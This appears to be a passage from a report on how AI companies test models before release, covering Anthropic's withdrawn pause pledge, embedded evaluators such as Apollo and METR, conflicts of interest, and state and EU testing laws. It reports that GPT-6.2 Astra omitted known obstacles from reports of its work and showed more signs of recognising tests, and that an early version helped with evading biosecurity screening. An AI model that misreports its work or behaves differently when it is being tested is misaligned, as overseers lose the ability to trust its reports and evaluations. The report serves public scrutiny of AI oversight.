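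On 17 November, about seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It also resisted jailbreaks less well at first, so OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses.

Leaving out an obstacle is a milder fault than inventing a result, but both mislead the user about the work. The press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra didn't identify the two evaluations it failed, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed them. Mowshowitz adds that the newer model shows more signs of recognising tests. If so, it may behave worse than the older model even if their scores are similar.

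### Anthropic's promise to pause

OpenAI made these decisions itself. A company can also promise in advance to stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

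Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer may not make anyone safer. In a passage that Axios quotes, it wrote that if a careful company stops while others continue with weak protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The companies with weak protections would then build the most capable models, and the one that stopped would lose its influence over how the industry works.

But every company in a close race can make this argument, including the careless ones. A promise to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that situation. The company also judges for itself how large its lead is and whether its safeguards are adequate. In Anthropic's defence, a promise it would have broken under pressure would have been worse than none, because outsiders might have relied on it. That is a reason to doubt voluntary promises in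 general, but it doesn't show that continuing is safe.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that in August, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Days later, OpenAI paused some of its training. A company can therefore pause without its main rival, at least briefly, but two weeks is too short to show whether OpenAI would accept losing its lead.

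Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the pause was a good sign. For her, pacing development means labs give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, expects the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify its own models' behaviour.

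Anthropic now puts more weight on rules that would bind all AI developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and by December he had published a second essay with five elements he wants in AI legislation, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. This is consistent with the company's reason for dropping its pledge, since such a law would remove the fear of falling behind.

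### What outside assessors add

A company that decides to release a model before testing is finished is judging its own work. OpenAI values outside assessors as protection against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one hopes to find.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example of testing that led to a fix before release. SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, an early version of the model rarely refused to help with evading screening measures. OpenAI supplied a new version, which refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The filters had blocked these requests all along, so customers were probably never exposed, but the early version would have offered little protection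 if someone had got past the filters.

Eighteen days were enough for this because refusals are quick to test, but finding out how a company uses agents internally or whether its monitoring works would take longer. In September the heads of several AI companies therefore promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

OpenAI signed its first four agreements of this kind on 16 November. The table is based on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

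| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether monitoring would catch them | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets priorities within that run; the scope of a second study is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
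| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Critics think these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. Apollo Research needs approval for substantive conversations with employees who aren't on an agreed list. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what the assessors are missing.

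OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

The rules on publication may matter as much as access. Apollo Research can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed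 still think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They may hold a grudge, but they had also worked closely with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four studies will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This limits how much they can contribute to a release decision, as does their timing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it signed the agreements, so the new assessments couldn't have informed that decision. If Apollo's team started at once, it would finish in mid-March 2027, by which time OpenAI may have released another model or two. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments instead, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded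 Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

### Who pays them

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, or 20 times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre.

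Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, though it believes the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from governments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. An assessor that depends on its client's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting the client, though its findings can still be accurate. Company auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, but they have professional standards and legal duties, while embedded evaluators don't yet have settled standards.

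Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day Anthropic announced its choice, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter on embedded evaluation. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with AI companies. It is hard to see how Accenture meets that condition. Anthropic can reply that the deal isn't exclusive and that it has promised more evaluators, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports. A large firm may also be able to supply staff quickly in a field where few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, as the industry's Frontier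 Model Forum acknowledges.

METR avoids the problem of fees by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. It assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. But an unpaid assessor still needs the company to give it access, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

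The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's new role resembles contract work for OpenAI. The arrangement may be a useful way to make models safer, but Goodfire shouldn't count as an independent check on OpenAI's researchers when they are the main readers of its work.

### What the law requires

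ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its four agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadlines for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards would not be breaking the law.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk. They must use up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the work. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sets no minimum compute, staff or time for testing. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice commit to giving evaluators adequate amounts of all three.

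California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The act doesn't specify which tests to run or how long they should last. A company that breaks an ambitious plan can therefore be in more legal trouble than one that follows a modest plan. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every half hour in early 2026.

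New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and, like California's law, doesn't set a minimum amount of testing. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. If those audits check companies against their own plans, a company that planned two days of testing could pass by doing two days.

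Lawmakers would find it hard to set a lasting minimum token budget for tests. If a law had set the minimum at AISI's old limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a company could now comply by running a test that greatly understates its model's cyber ability. A rule requiring some test runs to last as long as customers' longest jobs would adjust as agents improved.
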